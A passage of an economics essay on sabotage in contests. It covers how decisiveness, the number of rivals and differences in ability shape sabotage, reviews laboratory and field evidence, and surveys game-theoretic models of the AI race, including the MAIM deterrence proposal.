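Greater decisiveness first strengthens the incentives for effort and sabotage, then almost removes them. At r = 2, the leader can still lose, and output matters more than at r = 1. At r = 8, the result is nearly certain, and small changes in either side's output barely affect it. Decisiveness multiplies the gains from effort and sabotage by the same factor, so, as before, it does not change the return to one relative to the other.

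For a given lead, the factor peaks when r equals 1.54 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of outputs. That r is about 16 for a 10% lead and 0.67 for a tenfold lead. At the peak, the leader wins about 82% of the time, whatever the size of the lead. In the logistic form, the factor peaks when k times the gap is 1.54, and the leader's chance of winning is again 82%. With normally distributed luck, the leader's chance at the peak is 84%.

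Beviá and Corchón's warning about sabotage in highly responsive contests therefore applies mainly to close contests. Likewise, Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in contests with several rounds, sabotage no longer makes sense if one contestant enters the final round with a lead that no rival can overcome.

The table holds outputs fixed, but contestants also respond to a lead by changing their effort and sabotage. Suppose contestant 1 is more productive, so each hour of work yields more output. Under the ratio form with proportional damage, two contestants with the same costs still choose the same effort and sabotage, so contestant 1's lead in output equals its lead in productivity. With V at 24 and c, d and β all at 1, each side's sabotage is as follows.

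| Contestant 1's productivity relative to contestant 2's | Sabotage at r = 1/3 | Sabotage at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Twice as high | 0.99 | 1.86 |
| Ten times as high | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Sabotage is heaviest when productivities are close, as Liu and colleagues also found, but a productivity gap reduces it much more in a decisive contest. A tenfold gap reduces sabotage by 9% at r = 1/3 and by half at r = 1. Raising r from 1/3 to 1 therefore doubles sabotage between equals but adds only about a tenth when one side is ten times as productive. With that tenfold gap, sabotage peaks at 1.11 when r is 0.67 and falls to 0.86 by r = 1.2.

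Inequality does not discourage contestants in every model. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) examine the common claim that a weaker contestant gives up and the stronger one then relaxes. Among frequently used models, they find only one that matches this claim exactly. Its two equivalent versions are the ratio form with ability multiplying effort, as in the example above, and Lazear and Rosen's tournament with ability added to effort. In other models, inequality may raise total effort, or its effect may depend on how the inequality arises.

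Their paper does not cover sabotage, but the distribution of luck also affects the incentive to sabotage. Under Che and Gale's linear formula, for example, a lead does not weaken that incentive until the result is certain.

### More than two rivals

With two contestants, any chance of winning that the victim of sabotage loses goes to the saboteur. A third contestant takes part of that gain. Suppose three equal contestants compete in the ratio form with r = 1, and one of them halves another's output. The victim's chance of winning falls from 33% to 20%, while the saboteur's and the bystander's chances each rise to 40%. With six contestants, the victim loses 7.6 percentage points and the saboteur gains only 1.5.

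When there are more than two contestants, sabotaging one rival also helps the others, so the saboteur gets only part of the benefit. According to Amegashie's overview, Konrad calls this the dispersion effect and therefore describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon. A contestant who works harder, by contrast, keeps the whole improvement in their own chances.

The size of the effect follows from the ratio form. Adding 1% to contestant 1's own output is worth r·p₁(1 − p₁), while removing 1% of contestant j's output is worth r·p₁·pⱼ. Dividing the second by the first gives

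pⱼ ÷ (1 − p₁) = yⱼ^r ÷ (sum of y^r over all of contestant 1's rivals)

With n equal contestants, this fraction is 1/(n − 1) for any r. Cutting one rival's output by 1% is therefore worth half as much as raising one's own by 1% when there are three contestants, and a fifth as much when there are six. The fractions add up to 1 across all rivals, so cutting every rival's output by 1% is worth as much as raising one's own by 1%. This is the ratio-form counterpart of Huang and colleagues' result for three contestants in the noise-based form.

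If the first unit of sabotage has a cost, decisiveness can still determine whether any sabotage occurs. With V = 100, β = 0.1, constant costs and d = 1, the first unit of proportional sabotage against one of n − 1 equal rivals is worth 10r/n². Two contestants start to sabotage each other once r exceeds 0.4, and three once r exceeds 0.9. Four would need an r above 1.6, but their pure equilibrium no longer exists once r exceeds 4/3.

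A third contestant also makes elimination less attractive. In the earlier example with r = 1/8, removing one of two equal rivals raises the attacker's chance of winning from a third to a half. That gain is worth 4, but the sabotage costs about 8.3 if its cost depends on the total amount of sabotage. With only one rival, elimination raised the attacker's chance from a half to one, a gain worth 12.

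#### Choosing a target

If the rivals are unequal, r no longer cancels out. Suppose contestant 1 faces one rival with an output of 100 and another with an output of 50.

| r | Value of cutting the stronger rival's output, relative to an equal proportional gain in one's own | The same for the weaker rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Here greater decisiveness does favour sabotage over productive effort, but only sabotage of the strongest rival. In a noisy contest, harming the stronger rival partly benefits the weaker one, who might win. This benefit shrinks as the contest becomes more decisive, because the weaker rival has little chance and the contest is almost entirely between the other two. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the extreme case, in which a contestant who is sure that one rival will beat all the others has no reason to sabotage anyone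 else.

The choice of target also depends on the type of damage. With subtractive sabotage in the ratio form, the gain from removing one unit of a rival's output is proportional to yⱼ^(r − 1). When r is 1, only the sum of the rivals' outputs matters, so the gain is the same whichever rival loses the unit. Suppose one rival has an output of 50 and another has 100. When r is ½, removing a unit from the weaker rival is worth 1.4 times as much as removing one from the stronger. When r is 4, removing a unit from the stronger rival is worth eight times as much as removing one from the weaker. With proportional damage, the first unit of sabotage is always worth more against the stronger rival.

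#### Attacks that equalise the chances

In Münster's noise-based contest with three or more contestants, a contestant always gains most from destroying a unit of the strongest rival's output. Suppose sabotage is subtracted from a rival's output and its cost depends only on the total amount. If every contestant sabotages all their rivals, those rivals must end up equally strong, because otherwise a contestant could gain by shifting some sabotage from a weaker rival to a stronger one. Everyone therefore has a 1/n chance of winning, however much their abilities differ.

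For example, three contestants compete for a prize of 600, and when they are level, another unit of output raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The costs of effort and of total sabotage each rise with the square of the amount, with a cost parameter of 1 for the two able contestants and 2 for the less able one. Münster's conditions give the choices below.

| | Each able contestant | Less able contestant |
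|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage carried out | 6 | 3 |
| Output lost to sabotage | 7 | 1 |
| Remaining output | 5 | 5 |
| Payoff | 110 | 155 |

Each of the three contestants wins a third of the time, but the two able ones each spend 90 on effort and sabotage, while the less able one spends 45. Ability is therefore a disadvantage, and Münster points out that the most able people may stay out of such contests as a result.

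Total sabotage per unit of effort is ½ for each of the three contestants. This is again the factor 1/(n − 1), which does not depend on the amount of luck. A modest reduction in luck would raise effort and sabotage in the same proportion but leave each contestant's chance of winning at one third. Greater decisiveness would then not help the ablest contestant win, which is usually the main reason to want it.

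This equality holds only if abilities don't differ too much. In Münster's example with squared costs, with two able contestants and one less able, the less able contestant's cost parameter can be up to 2.5 times that of the other two. With ten contestants, two of them able, the limit falls to about 1.6. Beyond these limits, nobody attacks the weakest contestants, and the strongest keep some advantage.

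Münster assumes that luck adds to output, while the ratio form corresponds to luck that multiplies it. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, prove that the two kinds of contest are the same game after a change of variables, even if the players are unequal. Their theorem covers effort and luck, but taking logarithms also works for sabotage if each unit removes a fixed percentage of the victim's remaining output. Attacking rival j is then worth r·p₁·pⱼ, so again a contestant who attacks every rival ends up facing rivals with equal chances. If each further unit removes a smaller percentage, as with division by 1 + βs, the attacks narrow the differences between rivals' chances without removing them.

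Contestants sometimes gain more by attacking a weaker rival than the strongest one. When Huang and colleagues give equal prizes to first and second place and a smaller one to third, contestants attack the weaker rival because they only need to avoid coming last. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe two other cases. In early rounds, contestants may attack weak rivals to knock them out. In contests between teams, attacking the weakest member can do the most harm if the members' efforts complement one another and have diminishing returns.

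## What do experiments and field data show?

A direct test of whether decisiveness favours sabotage would let contestants choose both productive effort and sabotage, vary the role of luck, and hold the prize and costs fixed. No published experiment appears to do all of this. Existing studies vary the prize, the cost of sabotage or how evenly matched the rivals are, so they test predictions about decisiveness only indirectly.

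*Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, has the closest design. It compares two games. In one, a player's chance of winning depends on their relative spending on conflict, while in the other, whoever spends more wins. The comparison isolates decisiveness, but spending only improves a player's own odds and does not reduce what the rival has spent. The design can therefore test whether decisiveness affects how much people fight, but not whether they prefer sabotage to effort.

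Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, compared four levels of competition intensity and found that more intense competition increased both effort and the tendency to sabotage. Intensity is broader than decisiveness, since a larger prize can also intensify a contest. The finding also doesn't show whether effort or sabotage grows faster.

### Changing the prize

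*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) provides the most informative laboratory evidence. Students were put into groups of one employer and three workers. In each of 30 rounds, the employer chose the total wages and the gap between the winner's pay and the losers'. Each worker then chose levels of effort and sabotage, and each unit of sabotage reduced the output of each of the other two workers by one unit. To represent luck, a computer added a random number to each worker's output, with all values from −60 to 60 equally likely, and the worker with the highest total won.

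The damage is subtractive and the contest noise-based. Between equal rivals, another unit of output raises the chance of winning by 1/120, because luck has a range of 120. Effort costs x²/70 and sabotage costs s²/20, so with a pay gap of V, the marginal rules are

V/120 = x/35 and V/120 = s/10

Sabotage per unit of effort should then be 2/7, or about 0.29, regardless of the pay gap or the range of luck. Doubling the range of luck has the same effect as halving the pay gap, so if the model is right, comparing different pay gaps is equivalent to comparing different levels of decisiveness.

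The table compares the predictions with estimates calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The estimates are for the midpoint of the 30 rounds, with the lower wage total and neutral instructions.

| Pay gap | Effort, predicted | Effort, estimated | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, estimated | Estimated sabotage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.24 |
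| 48 | 14 | 27.9 | 4 | 9.4 | 0.34 |
| 96 | 28 | 34.2 | 8 | 10.4 | 0.30 |
| 144 | 42 | 38.3 | 12 | 11.4 | 0.30 |
| 192 | 56 | 41.6 | 16 | 13.2 | 0.32 |

Workers made some effort and did some sabotage even when everyone earned the same. Each extra unit of pay gap added 0.11 units of effort and 0.04 units of sabotage, less than the 0.29 and 0.08 the theory predicts. When there was a prize to win, sabotage stayed at about 0.3 units per unit of effort even as the pay gap quadrupled, close to the predicted 0.29.

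This supports the prediction that stronger incentives don't change the mix of effort and sabotage when damage is subtractive and costs are squared. It would extend to decisiveness only if people respond to more luck as they do to a smaller prize, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The employer chose the contract, and workers responded to generosity with more effort. The higher wage total raised effort by about 9 units without changing sabotage. Workers have no reason to feel grateful for a change in the range of luck. A direct test could keep the pay gap at 192 and let luck range from −120 to 120. The theory predicts 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage, the same as for a pay gap of 96 with the original range of luck.

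When the instructions used the words "employer", "employee" and "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units, although the difference was only weakly significant. When the group could exchange messages, it fell to 4.4, and employers chose the high fixed wage almost half the time. The effect of wording suggests that people avoid sabotage partly for moral reasons, in which case experiments with neutral wording may overstate how much people would sabotage elsewhere. Employers seem to have anticipated sabotage, since they offered unequal pay in about 85% of cases when it was impossible but in only 59% when it was possible.

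Other experiments vary the prize in more realistic tasks. In *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, a field experiment by Dugar and Kamei (2025), workers could choose between pay schemes. They preferred steeper tournaments when impartial experts judged their work. When their peers judged it, sabotage rose sharply with the pay gap, and workers preferred more equal pay. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) varied both the payoffs and whether participants kept the same opponent. Those who kept the same opponent sabotaged less often but did more of it when they did, so researchers who record only how often people sabotage can miss changes in the amount.

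Sabotage can also discourage effort. Amegashie describes an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which participants did clerical work and privately reported the quantity and quality of one another's output. Participants lost nothing by under-reporting a rival's output, and those who expected to be under-reported worked less. The difference form predicts this drop in effort when damage is proportional but not when it is subtractive. A rival who marks down every piece of work by some fraction does proportional damage, although participants may also have worked less because the process seemed unfair.

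#### Football and T-shirt designs

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used football to test the effect of a larger prize, studying the Spanish league before and after it raised the reward for a win from two points to three. As Harbring and Irlenbusch explain, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used forwards and shots on goal as measures of effort, and defenders and yellow cards as measures of sabotage. For comparison, they used another competition with the same teams, in which the reward did not change. Measures of both effort and sabotage tended to rise.

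These measures are imperfect, since a team can add defenders without fouling anyone. The rule change also raised the reward for a win while leaving a draw worth one point, so its effect on incentives depended on the score. Near the end of a level match, scoring was now worth two extra points instead of one, while conceding still cost one. A team leading by one goal now lost two points instead of one if its opponent equalised. The new rule therefore gave level teams more reason to attack and leading teams more reason to stop their opponents by any means, so the overall mix of effort and sabotage could have moved either way.

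In 2015, Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport. An exception was a survey by Drago and Garvey, in which Australian employees reported less helping among colleagues when promotion brought larger gains. In a much larger study, *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) analysed 38 million ratings from 511 contests on Threadless, a website where members submit T-shirt designs and rate one another's work from zero to five stars. About 75,000 people took part over ten years.

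A low rating may be honest, so the researchers compared each person's ratings in weeks when they had a design in the contest with their ratings in other weeks. They also compared the ratings that competitors and outsiders gave to the same design. Sabotage would appear as extra zero-star ratings from competitors, but on average competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give a zero. About three quarters of competitors did rate their own designs, however, and 97% of those ratings were five stars.

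In 2005, Threadless doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Over the next six months, competitors' tendency to give rivals' designs zeros rose by 2.2 percentage points, and outsiders' ratings indicated that the designs also improved. The larger prize therefore increased both sabotage and effort, as in the laboratory. But competitors had been 3.7 points less likely than outsiders to give a zero before the change and were still 1.5 points less likely afterwards, so the average competitor had become less lenient but not a saboteur.

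### Making the contest closer

In the ratio and logistic forms, effort and sabotage are both most effective when contestants are evenly matched. Handicap horse races allow a test because they level the field by making better horses carry more weight. Brown and Chowdhury (2017) studied sabotage in these races in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*. According to Amegashie, an earlier version used 9,646 British races from 2010 and found that participants were substantially more likely to commit sabotage in handicap races than in others. Sabotage meant interference, such as forcing another horse off its line or taking another jockey's whip. There were 2,564 allegations and 847 guilty verdicts that year, or about nine verdicts per hundred races.

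The result fits the prediction about closeness, but it comes from differences in the gap between the rivals, so it doesn't test the effect of decisiveness. The number of fouls doesn't show whether jockeys also rode harder. Some of the difference in fouls may be accidental, since horses of similar speed spend more of the race close together.

Laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. Harbring and colleagues tested their model, in which sabotage raises rivals' costs, on 90 students in groups of three. Each group played 30 rounds with r equal to 1. Weak players' effort costs were 40% higher than strong players'. Before choosing effort, each player could pay 5 to raise either rival's costs. Winning was worth 1,000 more than losing.

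Sabotage cost so little that self-interested players should always have chosen it. They chose it least often in the most equal groups, 48% of the time when all three players were strong, compared with about 55% with two strong players and one weak one, and about 63% with one strong player and two weak ones. Since theory predicts maximum sabotage in every group, these differences must come from motives it leaves out, and they are weak evidence of how closeness affects the material gain from sabotage.

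Resignation may explain why weak players attacked a lone strong rival 74% of the time but attacked each of two strong rivals only about half the time. Players also exerted more effort than predicted, about 123 units instead of 79 in the equal groups, partly because they sabotaged less than predicted. A few players even worked harder the more their rivals sabotaged them, at a cost greater than the prize. When players could see who had attacked them, sabotage became less common, and the remaining attacks were often retaliation.

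An earlier version of the Threadless study, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), recalculated the results without any ratings from competitors. The winner changed in 12% of all contests and in 25% of close ones, defined as the tenth of contests in which the top ten designs had the most similar ratings. The same amount of biased rating will overturn a narrow lead more often than a wide one, so the difference does not show that people sabotaged more in close contests. Both figures are upper limits on how often strategic ratings changed the winner, because the calculation also removes honest ratings.

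In the same data, where contests averaged 407 entries, Riedl and colleagues found that competitors' tendency to give zeros was slightly greater in larger contests. This challenges the prediction that sabotage fades in large contests because most of its benefit goes to other rivals. A possible explanation is that a zero-star rating takes only one click, so even a tiny share of the benefit can justify it.

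### Making sabotage cheaper

The clearest change in deterrents to sabotage comes from judo, where a 2009 rule change reduced the consequences for fighters who broke up an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter examined 1,422 world championship fights and, as Amegashie reports, found that this behaviour increased considerably. They also surveyed 115 spectators at a tournament and concluded that sabotage made the fights less enjoyable to watch.

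Every form of the success function predicts more sabotage when sabotage has fewer drawbacks for the saboteur, so the increase does not help to choose between them. Less able fighters used sabotage more, and against abler opponents, which is more informative. The ratio form with subtractive damage does not fit this pattern, because it gives the leader the higher relative return to sabotage. The difference form with proportional damage fits better, because the weaker side has more to destroy. But differences in skill could explain the pattern equally well. A fighter who is poor at attacking may still be good at spoiling attacks, and Chen's promotion model predicts that such a person will favour sabotage in any form of contest.

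On Threadless, the most skilled designers were the most likely both to sabotage others and to be sabotaged. They were up to 4.5 percentage points more likely to give a zero to another highly skilled designer when competing than when not. The rating scale helps to explain this, because a zero takes four stars away from a design that deserves four but only one from a design that deserves one. A five-star rating, by contrast, adds four stars to a one-star design and only one to a four-star design. Skilled designers therefore gain less by inflating their own ratings and more by attacking their closest rivals. Riedl and colleagues suggest that good designers may also be better at recognising good designs, which makes it easier for them to choose targets.

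Riedl and colleagues found that among the least skilled fifth of designers on Threadless, those who received one standard deviation more sabotage were 16% less likely to enter the next week's contest. Among the most skilled fifth, those who received that much more sabotage were 12% more likely to enter. This second result does not support Münster's warning that the ablest people may stay out of contests in which everyone attacks them. Perhaps skilled designers enjoyed the fiercer competition, or took the attacks as a sign that they could win.

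### Estimating the success function

Laboratory experiments cannot show which success function describes real contests, because the experimenter chooses the formula. Researchers have to estimate it from contests whose results and inputs they can observe, such as battles with known troop numbers or matches between clubs with known wage bills. The two main forms give different equations for the odds:

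- Ratio form: ln(p₁/p₂) = r(ln y₁ − ln y₂)
- Logistic difference form: ln(p₁/p₂) = k(y₁ − y₂)

A researcher can fit each equation by choosing the value of r or k that makes the observed results most likely, then compare how well the two equations fit those results.

Data can distinguish the ratio form from the difference form only if the contests differ enough in scale. If an army of 10,000 beats one of 5,000 two times out of three, the ratio form fits with r = 1 and the difference form fits with k at about 0.00014. For armies of 100,000 and 95,000, the ratio form then predicts that the larger wins 51% of the time, while the difference form still predicts 67%. If the difference form were correct, a researcher would need about 80 battles between armies of these larger sizes to have an 80% chance of rejecting the ratio form at the 5% level. If instead every army had between 9,000 and 11,000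 soldiers, no realistic number of battles would be enough, because with r = 1 and k = 0.0001 both forms give the largest army a 55% chance of beating the smallest.

An alternative is to estimate a more general formula that includes both forms:

ln(p₁/p₂) = λ(y₁^a − y₂^a)/a

Here λ measures decisiveness. When a is 1, this is the difference form, and as a approaches zero, it becomes the ratio form. An estimate of a between 0 and 1 would suggest that neither form is quite right.

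Jia and colleagues discuss problems with data, endogeneity and the comparison of models. Endogeneity arises because contestants choose their inputs in response to things the researcher cannot see. Suppose fortresses make each defender worth three attackers, r is 1, and generals attack only when they outnumber the defenders three to one. Each attack then succeeds half the time. A researcher who knows the troop numbers but doesn't know about the fortresses would conclude that a threefold advantage makes no difference and estimate r as zero.

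Hidden sabotage can have the opposite effect, raising estimates of r. Researchers usually observe each side's effort but not the output left after its rival's sabotage. Suppose one side in a lottery contest (r = 1) exerts 100 units of effort and the other 50. Without sabotage, the odds are 2 to 1. If each side secretly destroys 20 units of the other's output, the outputs are 80 and 30 and the odds rise to 2.7 to 1. A researcher who saw only the efforts would estimate r at about 1.4.

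With proportional damage, sabotage leaves the odds unchanged if both sides do the same amount, but it makes the estimate of r too high if the stronger side does more. When β is 0.05 and the two sides do 60 and 20 units of sabotage, the odds become 4 to 1, which looks like an r of 2. A contest can therefore appear highly decisive because sabotage is common, even if decisiveness did not cause the sabotage.

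## Which success functions do models of the AI race assume?

Most models of the AI race describe a contest whose prize goes to whoever first builds AI far more capable than people. No one has won this race yet, so modellers have to assume a success function rather than estimate it from past results. In most of these models, a contestant speeds up by taking fewer safety precautions, which raises the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

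### The side that is ahead wins for certain

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, presented the first formal model of the AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins for certain. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

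If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the unknown capabilities act as luck and the contest is noise-based. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, so a smaller µ makes the contest more decisive. Suppose there are two teams and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Reducing µ from 1 to 0.5 then lowers the safety level each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

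Once everyone's capabilities are public, luck plays no part and the most capable team always wins. It cuts its safety just enough that the second team gains nothing by trying to overtake it. When µ is 1, the chance of disaster is then two thirds instead of a half, so Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can be dangerous. Teams can change only their own safety level, so they cannot sabotage each other.

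Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race with a similar rule and compared them with human players. In each round, a safe choice adds 1 to a player's progress and an unsafe choice adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with the most progress wins a prize of 100, and tied leaders split it. Over nine rounds, a player who makes one unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays safe, 9.5 to 9. But the unsafe choice also exposes the winner to a risk of losing everything, which in this case is 10% under the harshest of three risk settings.

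The seven language models that Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy. Even models that made unsafe choices at the same rate responded differently to the risk, to the rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules but kept poor track of the score, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their choices. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence of how players respond to a highly decisive contest, since a player that misjudges the score may not notice that one more unsafe round would win. Players could not sabotage their rivals in this game either.

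Timing decides the winner in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players watch the value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), V, rise and fall at random, and the first to deploy it takes the prize. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that it is equally likely to be safe or disastrous, that a disaster costs each player 100, and that the loser gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so when

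½V − 50 − 10 > −50

The expected loss from disaster, 50, appears on both sides and cancels, so players deploy once V exceeds 20. Yet deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 120. If a disaster caused a loss of 200, this second threshold would rise to 220, but players would still deploy at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The volatility of V affects neither threshold. It represents technological uncertainty about the size of the prize, not about who wins it, so it does not make the contest less decisive.

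The harm from a disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the rival will deploy instead. If both might hold back, the harm matters again.

### A lead raises the chance of winning

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between holding back at a baseline pace and accelerating development. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If they choose different speeds, the slower country has a lower chance, x. The lower x is, the more decisive the contest.

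For example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and each country loses 10 if either or both accelerate. If x is 30%, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. That gain is worth 16, which exceeds the loss of 10, so both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If x is 40%, the gain is worth only 8, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though mutual acceleration remains one. Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing: Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to race, while the players in his model are already racing.

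In another model, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chance of winning depends on monitoring. The first state to break an agreement wins about half the time if the other notices quickly, and possibly much more often if it can build a large lead before the other notices.

The clearest use of a standard success function is in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. They use the logistic difference form,

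p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is a state's lead in capability and σ is what they call technological uncertainty. Decisiveness is 1/σ, which takes the place of k. Each state either races or pauses. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's lead over a pausing rival, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster.

The states' choices depend mainly on the cost of a disaster, measured against the value of winning safely. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas give these thresholds:

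| Lowest cost of disaster at which a state pauses | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

A mutual pause is therefore easier to sustain when the contest is less decisive. In the formula, the two states' chances of building superintelligence always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it, and σ measures uncertainty about which one. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

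Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, apply the logistic form to shares of profit, with a factor γ in place of k. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's technology increases both its share and total profits, while the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond a certain ceiling. In one example, raising γ from 0 to 1 raises the ceiling from 1.0 to 3.5 and the rate of disaster at the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.8 per unit of time, so firms in a more decisive contest may take much greater risks. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or strongly suspect that it never will, they may race until disaster strikes. Firms choose only when to stop and cannot damage each other's technology.

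### Payoffs without a chance of winning

Other models have no success function. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises by a fixed percentage with each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller percentage with each unit of its rival's. Firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own pace, and a disaster can happen whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh mention threats to sabotage data centres only when reviewing other work.

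*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has an even simpler payoff for the geopolitical race: a country's own capability minus ψ times its rival's.

None of these models includes sabotage, but their payoffs imply how much it would be worth. With the last formula, removing a unit of the rival's capability is worth ψ times as much as adding a unit to one's own. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, removing a unit is always worth less than adding one, because profit depends less on the rival's capability than on the firm's own. These ratios don't depend on decisiveness because neither payoff contains a success function.

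In *Racing to Ruin*, greater decisiveness favours sabotage. In the example above, if the firms are level and γ is 1, another unit of a firm's own technology raises its current profit by 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from a larger share and 0.3 from larger total profits. Removing a unit of the rival's technology affects only the share, so the relative return to sabotage is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. If γ is 2, the relative return is 1/1.3, or 0.77. Decisiveness does not cancel out here because the size of the prize is not fixed, as with partners who share what they produce. These figures leave out the risk of disaster, which would raise the relative return to sabotage further, since advancing the frontier adds to that risk and setting a rival back does not.

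### Sabotage without a success function

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a model in which sabotage is central. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but when they play only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all reduce stability. Shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. The abstract describes strategies and payoffs, but no formula that turns capabilities into chances of winning.

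In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose preventing a race through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps by covertly degrading its training runs or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Expecting this, states would not try. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate, verify each other's activities and build data centres far from cities.

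The proposal has no success function, but its argument assumes that the race could suddenly become very decisive, because a small lead could quickly turn into total dominance once AI systems carry out AI research without human help. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that attacks, or the threat of them, make such a lead harder to achieve, which is a reason not to race.

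Jason Ross Arnold raises the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which is that states cannot reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. China might stockpile chips for ordinary cloud computing and be attacked by mistake. Or a better algorithm might bring a breakthrough that nobody watching chips and data centres would notice in time. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised American policymakers partly because it needed far less computing infrastructure than they expected.

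In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility could lead to conflict but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would have reason to attack threatening projects with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least adds communication and verification. They also say most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, long enough to respond. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not establish that states can see well enough for the threat to deter anyone. That depends on how often they would miss a real bid or attack a harmless project.

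The table compares the main models and proposals.

| Work | What determines the result | What sets decisiveness | Available moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Highest score wins | Range of unknown capabilities, µ | Choose a safety level |
| Pham and colleagues | Most progress wins | Any lead is enough | Safe or unsafe development |
| Tan | First to deploy wins | Any lead in time is enough | Deploy or wait |
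| Abraham and colleagues | Faster side is more likely to win | How far x is below 50% | Baseline or accelerated development |
| Roussel and colleagues | Logistic chance of winning | 1/σ | Race or pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Logistic share of profits | γ | Continue or stop |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Profit depends on both capabilities | No success function | Choose a speed |
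| Root | Payoffs from each pair of strategies | No success function in the abstract | Include cooperation and sabotage |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Argued in words | No success function | Include racing and sabotage |

None of these works is known to combine an explicit success function with sabotage as a possible move.

### Adding sabotage to the moratorium model

The formula that Roussel and colleagues use makes it easy to add sabotage. Suppose a state can lower its rival's position by D. Its lead rises from Δ to Δ + D, and its chance of winning becomes

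1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(Δ + D)/σ))

The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)/σ, so a small amount of sabotage raises the chance of winning by about

p(1 − p) · D/σ

If the states are level and D is 0.05, this gives a gain of 12.5 percentage points when σ is 0.1 and 6.25 when σ is 0.2. The exact gains are as follows.

| Saboteur's lead before the attack | Gain when σ = 0.1 | Gain when σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
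| None | 12.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.3 | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |

The assumed σ determines how much an attack is worth and so whether it is worth making. As before, the effect of greater decisiveness reverses when one side is well ahead. Roussel and colleagues use σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 as illustrations and do not estimate them from data, so the model cannot establish whether sabotage would benefit the attacker in practice.

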